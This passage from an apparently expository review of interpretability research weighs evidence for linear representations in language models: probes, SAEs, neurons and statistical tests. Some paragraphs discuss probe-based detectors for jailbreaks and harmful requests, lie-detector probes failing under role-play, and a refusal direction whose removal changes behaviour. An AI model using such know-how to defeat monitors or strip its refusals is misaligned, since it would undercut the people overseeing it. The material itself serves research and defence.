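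The accuracy of Gemma's own answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories presented as stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious.

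The cause here is a change of context, and the experiment's results don't require a nonlinear code. Gemma may represent factuality along a direction that a conversation can reverse for particular topics. Alternatively, the direction may always have stood for "true according to the character I am playing", which is normally the same as true. In that case its meaning stayed the same and the researchers mislabelled it, much as "black" was the wrong label for Othello discs that the network classified as "mine" or "yours". The switching during the argument fits this second interpretation, and Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on roles. But they didn't identify the mechanism, and the new label needs to predict readings in conversations other than those that suggested it before it can be accepted.

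The probe read activations after the answer was already in place, so these results show more about how the model forms a representation than about how it uses one. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma at the token before the answer. With no earlier conversation, their vector made the model more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, the same vector made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation it worked roughly as intended. So a vector that works in one long conversation may not work in another. Similarly, a lie detector built from a probe could fail to flag a false statement because the model is playing someone who believes it. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so tests on small models may miss it.

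### Facts that a model has seen often

Whether researchers find a linear representation may depend on how often the relevant words appeared in the model's training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined this for factual relations, such as those between a country and its capital or a musician and an instrument, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*.

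They tested a more flexible kind of linearity than a single step from one word to another. If s is the activation for the subject, say "Miles Davis", and o is the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet", the relation is linear if one matrix W and one vector b give

o ≈ Ws + b

for every subject. Adding a fixed step is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged. The researchers estimated W and b from the model's behaviour on eight examples. They then used the result to edit other subjects, for instance to make the model predict that Miles Davis played the guitar. They call the share of successful edits the relation's causality score.

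For OLMo, a family of open models with public training data, Merullo and colleagues counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. These counts correlated with the causality scores (r = 0.82). Relations reached average scores above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The researchers checked the OLMo models at eight stages of training and found that when a relation reached these thresholds made no difference. Some relations became linear at lower counts, and three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

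A score is often low because the model hasn't learned the facts. But OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time when given a few examples, and the causality score for that relation was still only 44%. The average star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times. The model must recall these facts in some way that one matrix doesn't describe.

That could mean that the model uses a nonlinear method, that it handles different groups of stars in different linear ways, or that eight examples gave a poor estimate of W. In their table of evidence, Lee and colleagues correctly list low-frequency relations under "Representation not found" rather than as nonlinear. The test also concerns the path from subject to answer, so even if that path is nonlinear, the activation for a star may still store its properties as directions.

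The thresholds matter for the weak claim because researchers tend to look for familiar concepts, such as sentiment, sex, plurals and capital cities, which are very common in training text. If linear representations form mainly for common concepts, the successes in finding them lead us to overestimate how much of a model is linear. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether rare concepts are less often linear or just harder to find with current methods.

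### If any map will do

More flexible methods might avoid these failures of linear ones, but a sufficiently flexible method succeeds whatever the model is doing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

Such a test starts with an algorithm that has an intermediate variable. The researcher looks for an invertible map that rewrites the network's activations in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher then copies those coordinates from one input to another, converts the result back into an ordinary activation and runs the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the result counts as a success. DAS, which Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment, is a test of this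 kind in which the map can only rotate or reflect the activation space.

The four words in the plane show what goes wrong without that limit. No direction picks out "royal or female, but not both", the property that "king" and "woman" share. But an unrestricted map can give the words any new coordinates we like:

queen → (0, 0), man → (0, 1), king → (1, 0), woman → (1, 1)

The first coordinate now equals the property, so a probe can read it directly. Changing it from 0 to 1 turns "queen" into "king", and when we convert back, the model behaves as if the word had the property. The same method works for any property that two of the four words share, even one chosen at random. We built the property into the map, so we learn nothing about the model when the probe and the intervention succeed.

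Sutter and colleagues prove that this happens in general under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. Every input must produce a different activation at every layer, and every output must be reachable from some activation at every layer. The network must have enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps, and it must solve the task. Any algorithm for that task then passes the test. Roughly, because each activation identifies its input, the map can work like an enormous lookup table, matching each combination of inputs the experimenter makes to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm would give.

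The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from data, so they also tested this. Their language task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at about step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Rotations came close to perfect only at the end, and their success roughly followed the model's accuracy.

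The dilemma in the title is that if researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, every algorithm passes the test and passing is uninformative. The test therefore needs some restriction on the maps, but that need is no reason to think that networks store variables in a way that fits the restriction.

Rotations succeeded when the model could do the task and mostly failed when it couldn't, which seems to support linearity. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't formally justify it. They also note that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so a linear map can apparently learn some of the task on its own.

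Another possible restriction is to require the map to work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, which showed that it was close to memorisation. Researchers can also penalise complicated maps, though earlier debates about probes never settled how much complexity to allow. A third option is to propose a nonlinear code specific enough that a test could rule it out, such as the onion code. A fourth is to check that a nonlinear probe does badly on a network with random weights, as the probe for the Othello board did.

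Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. By that standard, a linear result is stronger evidence than an equally accurate nonlinear one, because fewer maps could have produced it by accident. If linear maps fail, that shows only that researchers need to try maps restricted in some other way.

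## How much of a model's activity do linear features explain?

Examples of features that are directions are enough to support the weak claim. The strong claim also requires that such directions account for nearly all of a model's activity. SAEs can help check this. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, an SAE with the right dictionary should rebuild the activations almost exactly, and the model should behave almost as before when it runs on the rebuilt activations. What the SAE fails to rebuild should include any nonlinear features, but also any linear features that the SAE missed.

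### From 512 neurons to millions of features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported an early success from Anthropic, using SAEs on a one-layer transformer. The model's MLP had 512 neurons, many of which responded to unrelated things. One was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and looked closely at one with 4,096. They argued that a typical entry had an understandable meaning, and that several entries had specific causal effects but did not match any single neuron.

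Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method, the SAE, because a more powerful one might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE finds its features with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, much as an MLP does. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

At about the same time, Hoagy Cunningham's team used SAE features to trace what determined a small model's choice between two names in a sentence. By mid-2024, Barez and colleagues recount, researchers were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Adly Templeton's team at Anthropic trained the 34-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and steering with its Golden Gate Bridge entry gave causal evidence that a feature found this way could change what a large model wrote.

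These examples show little about how much of a model's activity linear features explain, which researchers often measure as the share of loss recovered. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Suppose a model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 11.0 when someone deletes the activations at one layer, and is 3.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The SAE has then recovered 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%, but the remaining rise of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token typically falls by about a third. The percentage is high mainly because deleting a whole layer's activations raises the loss so much.

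Even a perfect reconstruction might omit a feature, because the features a model reads from an activation don't have to be the pieces that add up to it. The neuron that picked out "queen" in an earlier example read the direction R + F, the sum of royalty and femaleness. A dictionary containing only R and F reconstructs the activations for all four words exactly, but it has no entry for the combined score that the neuron uses. Adding that entry to the sum would count royalty and femaleness twice.

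### Dark matter

In July 2024, Olah called the features that SAEs had not yet found a kind of "dark matter". He compared SAEs to a telescope that at first shows only the brightest stars, because SAEs find the most common features first. Rarer features might represent individual coffee shops or passages the model has memorised. He thought these rare features could be the vast majority, though less important because they are uncommon, and that some might be too rare for anyone ever to find.

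On this account the leftover is linear, and larger dictionaries should keep reducing it. But Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error was best described by a curve that levels off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the error consists of. (This Smith is Logan Smith, not Lewis.) They took existing SAEs for three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ran them on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, and calculated

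error = activation − reconstruction

They then fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. On activations it hadn't been fitted to, the map typically accounted for about half of the variation in the error, with a range of 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, and a linear probe accounted for 70% to 95% of its variation.

A small example shows why some of an SAE's error is predictable. Suppose an activation (a, b) holds two features, one along each axis. The SAE has an entry only for the first feature, and that entry stays off when a is below 0.5.

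| Activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0.4, 2) | (0, 0) | (0.4, 2) |

The second number in the error always equals b, so a linear map predicts it exactly. The first number rises with a until a reaches 0.5 and then drops to zero, which no linear map can reproduce.

Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable part "nonlinear error", but it need not come from nonlinear features. In the example, both features are directions, and the nonlinearity comes from the SAE. They suspect that the nonlinear error of real SAEs also comes largely from the SAE itself. In their model, the predictable part consists mostly of directions missing from the dictionary and a "dense" component that no sparse dictionary can capture. The dense component could be random noise or nonlinear features such as an onion code. So if language models have such features, they may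 be in the part of the error labelled linear.

To check this interpretation, they treated SAE reconstructions as real activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's own mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to its output. The method worked much worse on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real features being arranged somewhat like those in an SAE.

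The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, as Olah's account implies. But in the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size across SAEs with very different dictionary sizes, as long as they used the same number of entries per token. At other layers, it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. In an SAE with about 16,000 entries, the two parts were roughly equal. If the trends continued, even an extremely large SAE would leave some of both parts.

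Both parts of the error hurt the model's predictions. When the researchers ran the model on reconstructions and restored one part at a time, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored. They also trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are consistent with the unpredictable part containing fewer undiscovered features, but they are small.

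One of their tests supports linearity. Suppose an activation is a sum of perpendicular features, each of which is either absent or has a strength of 3. Each feature present adds 9 to the activation's squared length. It also adds 9 to the dot product of the activation with 3 times the sum of all the feature directions. A linear probe can therefore predict the squared length exactly, and in the real models a linear probe came close to doing so. But a model with circular features could also pass the test, because a circle of weekdays adds the same amount to the squared length whatever the day is.

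### A detector for harmful requests

People also judge SAEs by whether they help with a practical task. In 2025, Lewis Smith (who wrote the essay on the strong feature hypothesis), Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot with SAEs. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of other kinds, including new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They expected a detector built from a few SAE entries to be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to learn accidental patterns, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

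Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect on the new prompts, scoring 0.999 out of 1. No single SAE entry could match it even on the training prompts. A combination of about 20 entries matched it there but did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.0018 lower than the original probe on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 lower on new kinds, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly in unfamiliar cases.

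The SAE did help reveal a flaw in the training data, which was that only the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Removing such clues probably improved the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could identify this kind of flaw about as well. Smith's team decided to give SAE research lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to decompose models completely, mainly because it wants to help with immediate safety problems.

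These results count against SAEs but support the linear hypothesis. A single direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, even on prompts unlike those used to find it. This is evidence that the model forms a linear representation of harmfulness, though it doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Which assumption failed?

An SAE assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once, and it relies on training to find them. When it fails, either assumption could be wrong, or training may not have found the features.

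Suppose a hundred features were active at every token, each with its own direction. An SAE that used about 60 entries per token, like many of those Engels and colleagues studied, couldn't represent them all. Its error would be evidence against sparsity but not against linearity. Gao and colleagues had suggested that the error levels off for a similar reason, because of a component with denser structure than SAE features.

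The pressure towards sparsity can also distort a dictionary when the features really are sparse. If "dog" always occurs with "animal", an SAE can activate one fewer entry by including the animal direction in its dog entry and leaving the animal entry inactive. The animal entry then appears to mean "animal, except dogs". Researchers call this feature absorption, and it may be one reason why a single SAE entry makes a poor detector. In July 2024, Anthropic researchers tried to measure how reliably entries were active when their concepts were present, using Claude to judge whether passages were relevant to each concept. They found some evidence that several entries together covered a broad topic, but couldn't tell whether this explained every case where an entry was inactive although its concept was present.

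If a change in how an SAE is trained reduces a fault while the model stays the same, the fault can't be due to how the model stores its features. Smith and colleagues say that Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activations, have made substantial progress on absorption. They also changed the sparsity penalty in their own SAEs, which largely removed entries that were active on many tokens and often made no sense, while making reconstruction only slightly worse. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, warns that lower reconstruction error may not be a good guide to how useful an SAE is.

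Other changes have helped less. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and used a more powerful method to choose entries for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variation by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. So the ordinary SAE's cruder method of choosing entries probably isn't the main cause of the unpredictable part, though the dictionary itself could still be wrong.

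Smith and colleagues could not identify the cause of their own result either. Their SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Or "harmful intent" may be a mixture of a great many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have a short list of entries for it, though each of those concepts could still be a direction.

### Back to single neurons

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed too muddled to study directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, argued that most neurons are not muddled. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treated each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related ones.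 Researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These estimates depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

Cammarata thinks that when a neuron responds to apparently unrelated things, it is often because training extended what it originally detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that the network had packed unrelated things together to save space. Cammarata also trained versions of an image network over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated things.

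Other work from 2026 supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a set of features as SAEs did, and that about a hundred neurons could control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

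Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on two very different prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

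Interpretable neurons would fit the linear hypothesis well, because each neuron adds a fixed vector w to the stream, multiplied by its activation a:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

This sum is exact in any transformer, even one with random weights, so it isn't evidence that the neurons have meanings. But if each neuron has one meaning, then each term is a feature with its own direction, and a stronger activation adds more of that feature. The neurons account for the whole MLP output by definition, so there is no reconstruction error, and the remaining difficulty is describing the neurons correctly.

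The same finding would weaken the case for superposition among the neurons. Each neuron in an MLP is its own axis in the space of activations, and these axes are perpendicular. If most features match single neurons, the MLP isn't representing many more features than it has neurons. Training can also produce mixed neurons, which respond to more than one feature, without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, three tokens are equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is at best ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely in either state, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training would favour the mixed neuron.

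Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. If most of those neurons do represent different features, the stream must hold features in superposition whenever it has to keep them all distinguishable. Cammarata's argument could still be right, because it is mainly about whether networks mix unrelated concepts in a neuron.

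The work on neurons is also relevant to Olah's dark matter. Llama 3.1 8B has fewer than half a million neurons, far too few for every street corner and café to have one. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model may not need a separate direction for each coffee shop, in which case there is no such direction for SAEs to miss.

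*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread. It reports that splitting a neuron's activations into groups gave explanations that matched the neuron's behaviour better than a single description did. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings, but argue that one meaning usually accounts for most of a neuron's effect.

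How much linear features explain depends largely on weak activations, which are harder to describe. Tigges and colleagues studied a model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, reports that the share of neurons kept in that model rises from about 8% to 18% if one also counts an expert that is active for every token.

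The reply also reports how many neurons other models must keep to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, a full account of the model's activity on one token would be very long. An average loss can also hide rare cases. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. An activation that hardly matters in ordinary text might matter in those situations.

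For practical work, neurons seem competitive with other directions but not clearly better. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons were better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

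## How to state and test a claim of linearity

The nonlinear features that researchers have reported don't refute the weak claim, and no number of others would, because the claim is only that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues point out that its defenders can answer any counterexample with "that wasn't one of the *some* features".

This matters because many papers rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how they use it, placing some in more than one group. The largest group, 38 papers, uses the hypothesis to justify linear methods such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Eleven papers report supporting examples, six report counterexamples, two apply statistical tests, and one studies when linearity holds. Lee and colleagues borrow the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong" for claims that rest on the hypothesis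 as a slogan. They also mention a 2021 study by White and others, in which a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical trees more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### One model, one location, one feature, one dataset

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many small ones. A researcher first fixes a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. Let h(x) be the activation at that location for an input x, and y(x) the feature's true value. The researcher also chooses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix W and a vector b for which

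average loss between Wh(x) + b and y(x) ≤ ε

The average is over the whole dataset. For a yes-or-no feature, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so ε = 0.05 allows the probe to be wrong on up to 5% of the examples.

This condition covers only whether the model has formed the representation. Lee and colleagues add a separate condition for whether the model uses it. When the researcher edits the activation in a specified way, the model's output must change as it would if the feature itself had changed.

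The main advantage of a claim in this form is that a test can show it to be false. Its main limitation is that success at one layer implies nothing about the next. Defending the strong hypothesis would require collecting many such results and deciding which features to count, and the definition doesn't help with that.

The definition can also be too easy to meet. If 96% of the sentences in a dataset have singular subjects, a probe that always predicts "singular" has an error of 4%, which is within a 5% tolerance. The tolerance therefore has to be stricter than the error of the best constant guess. W can also have several rows, so weekdays arranged in a circle meet the definition if the researcher defines the feature as the sine and cosine of the day's angle. The definition doesn't distinguish one-dimensional features from multidimensional ones, and it doesn't test whether features combine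 by addition.

### When two representations count as the same

Even a claim about one layer of one model may depend on the coordinates used for the activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts versions of the hypothesis by which changes of coordinates count as irrelevant in each. A "group" here is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, and its "action" is what they do to the activations. The paper compares three groups, and the table shows some properties that each leaves unchanged.

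| Transformations that count as redescription | Properties that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any reversible linear change, plus a shift | Whether a linear probe can read a feature, whether word pairs share a step, how many dimensions the activations span |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | All of the above, plus cosines between directions and the ranking of principal components |
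| Rotations, reflections and shifts | All of the above, plus lengths, distances and an SAE's reconstruction error |

The basic claims of linearity belong in the first row, but much of the evidence for them consists of cosines and lengths, which belong in the second and third rows. A researcher who supports a linear claim with a cosine therefore assumes a particular geometry that the claim doesn't require.

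A probe's weights do not automatically work as a steering vector. As in Park and colleagues' theory, stretching the coordinates can change angles without changing the model's predictions. If a stretch multiplies the steering vector's first entry by ten, it divides the probe's first entry by ten, so a probe and steering vector that matched before may no longer match. Adding a probe's weights to an activation may still work, but a researcher who does so should say what geometry justifies it.

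The part of the model a researcher measures also matters. An attention head compares two vectors, a query and a key, by their dot product. Transforming all the queries and applying a compensating transformation to all the keys leaves these dot products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two keys. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys based on their cosines with one another, could therefore discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. This transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so the objection doesn't apply to cosines measured there.

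The same vector can also support two different claims. Arditi and others found a direction associated with a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. They added it to activations in one experiment and removed the activations' component along it in another. Both interventions worked, but the vector's length affects only the first result. A report of "a single refusal direction" therefore combines evidence about a step of a certain size with evidence about a line. Steering methods also differ in whether they rescale their vectors, so a strength of 2 may change activations much more in one study than in another.

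The paper accepts that a trained model has one particular set of weights, and that its cosines are facts about that model even if other weights would compute the same function. But it argues that researchers need to check that the geometry is stable across training runs before they generalise from it. They can follow the paper's recommendations without using the language of group theory. They should state what kind of object they found, how they found it, where in the model they looked and what they claim about the result.

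### Better than chance

Some researchers test whether a linear relation is stronger than chance would produce, instead of setting a tolerance. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vector for a whole is the sum of vectors for its parts. In one experiment they split 278 words into roots and suffixes, such as weight + y + ly for "weightily". They learned a vector for each part from all the words but one, added the vectors for the parts of the left-out word, and compared the sum with that word's real vector. To estimate what chance would produce, they repeated the procedure 100 times, each time shuffling the lists of parts among the words.

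The correct parts gave an error of 39.85, lower than the 43.91 of the best shuffle. But the predicted and real vectors had an average cosine of only 0.44. A prediction with that cosine can account for at most about a fifth of a vector's squared length, so a statistically significant linear relation can still leave most of the vector unexplained.

A high score can be meaningless too. Guo and colleagues also predicted sentence vectors from the concepts in each sentence, such as a location or a film genre. They used versions of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. Before BERT had any training, the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.9884 with the correct concepts and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, probably because an untrained BERT gives every sentence nearly the same vector, so almost any prediction scores well. After 20,000 steps of training, the score with the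 correct concepts had fallen to 0.8787, but the shuffled score had fallen further, to 0.7722. The gap between the two scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved that an ideally trained classifier recovers the hidden factors behind its data up to a linear transformation, provided that each class's factors cluster around a centre on a sphere in a particular bell-shaped pattern. In simulations with five factors, a linear map accounted for 99.8% of the factors' variation when this assumption held, and for 85.4% when the factors followed a more sharply peaked distribution. Nobody knows which pattern, if either, describes the factors behind real photographs or text.

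They then tested two real image classifiers on photographs that people had labelled for properties such as brightness. The null hypothesis was that a linear decoder would be right 50% of the time. Because they ran 85 tests, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 85 to avoid counting lucky results as discoveries. For most properties, the decoder did significantly better than 50%. But a linear decoder could also read "darker" and "brighter" from untrained networks or from the raw pixels, so beating 50% doesn't show that a network learned to represent these properties.

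Lee and colleagues object that a test of this kind requires strong assumptions about what activations would look like without linear representations. Rejecting one alternative also leaves many others possible. In the Othello network, for example, linear probes for a disc's colour beat the random-network baseline by about six percentage points, although the network stored whose disc it was rather than its colour. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that addition may fail only because their list of concepts was incomplete or badly defined.

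*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing results with those from networks with random weights, as well as with chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. In a similar example from the paper, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Comparisons with random networks can take little compute, since a trained network that beats 20 randomised ones gives a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper also suggests treating the dispute over linearity as a question of how much error the best linear explanation leaves. This is close to Lee and colleagues' tolerance, and it is more useful than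 asking whether there is any linear relation.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated networks whose inputs depended on two hidden variables. Once a network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly, even if the network's weights were random. A wide layer computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth target.

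They therefore reversed the probe and tried to predict the activations from the variables. In networks with 1,024 hidden units, the two variables accounted for 99% of the variation in activations after training with a penalty on large weights, 78% after training without it, and about 20% with random weights. This test is too strict for most claims about language models, because any one feature will account for little of the variation in an activation that holds hundreds of them. Another of their tests, which is easier to apply, checks whether a probe transfers to new conditions. They trained probes to locate objects in one style of drawing and tested them on another. For a trained vision model, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the new style, while for the same model with random weights it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

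### Testing one feature from start to finish

Grammatical number is a good feature for a worked test because it has two values and an obvious effect on the verb. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb "is" agrees with "author", even though the plural "teachers" is nearer. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) studies how BERT handles such sentences, and most of the steps in this test come from its experiment.

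The researcher should first state the claim, for example that layer 8 of BERT linearly represents the subject's number, with at most 5% error, in sentences where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Half the sentences should have singular subjects, so that a constant guess is wrong half the time. That other noun should differ in number from the subject in half the sentences, so that a probe can't succeed by reading the wrong noun. The researcher should also write down the layer, the token positions and the size of any edit before seeing the results.

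The next step is to compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one that has little capacity to memorise. To measure this capacity, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the words in the vocabulary random labels, which a probe could learn only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. The table shows their results for parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an earlier language model.

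| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe seemed to have a real advantage, with 92.3% accuracy against 89.0% for a simpler probe that multiplies the two words' activations through a single matrix. But when Hewitt and Liang penalised large weights in both probes, the simpler one scored 91.0% and the nonlinear one 90.5%. A probe with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%, so limiting capacity didn't completely rule out an advantage for nonlinear probes.

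For grammatical number, the nonlinear probe could have ten hidden units, and the control task could label each noun form "A" or "B" at random. The researcher should test both probes on nouns left out of their training data, where memorising doesn't help. If the linear probe got 20% of these nouns wrong and the small nonlinear probe 2%, with similar scores on the control task, that would count against linearity. The researcher should also run the same probes on BERT with random weights.

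The last step is to edit the activation h. Hao and Linzen trained a linear probe for number, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this to get up to eight perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the distances that h extends along them, the edited activation is

h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …)

With α = 1, the edit erases everything along these directions. With α = 2, it turns a reading of 3 into −3, which should change singular to plural or plural to singular. Hao and Linzen predicted in advance that such edits would make BERT choose the wrong verb. BERT would be right about half the time if the edit only erased information, but almost always wrong if the edit reversed the grammatical number.

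Before the edit, 91.7% of BERT's verbs were correct. After an edit to every token at layer 8, 84.6% were incorrect. This is strong evidence that BERT uses the edited directions, because random damage should push accuracy toward chance, not below it. Hao and Linzen found similar results in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points. But their main figures come from eight directions and α = 5, the largest settings they tried, which had the strongest effect. Smaller settings had weaker effects of the same kind. At α = 5, a reading of 3 becomes −12, four times as far from zero. The result supports a linear representation in a few dimensions, but it doesn't show that one direction is enough.

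A researcher should also make edits of the same size along random directions and check how often they change the verb. Hao and Linzen used random directions to test for side effects. Editing words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions didn't make BERT worse at predicting those words. The same edit along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 52.8 on average. So the number directions contained little that BERT needed for anything besides number.

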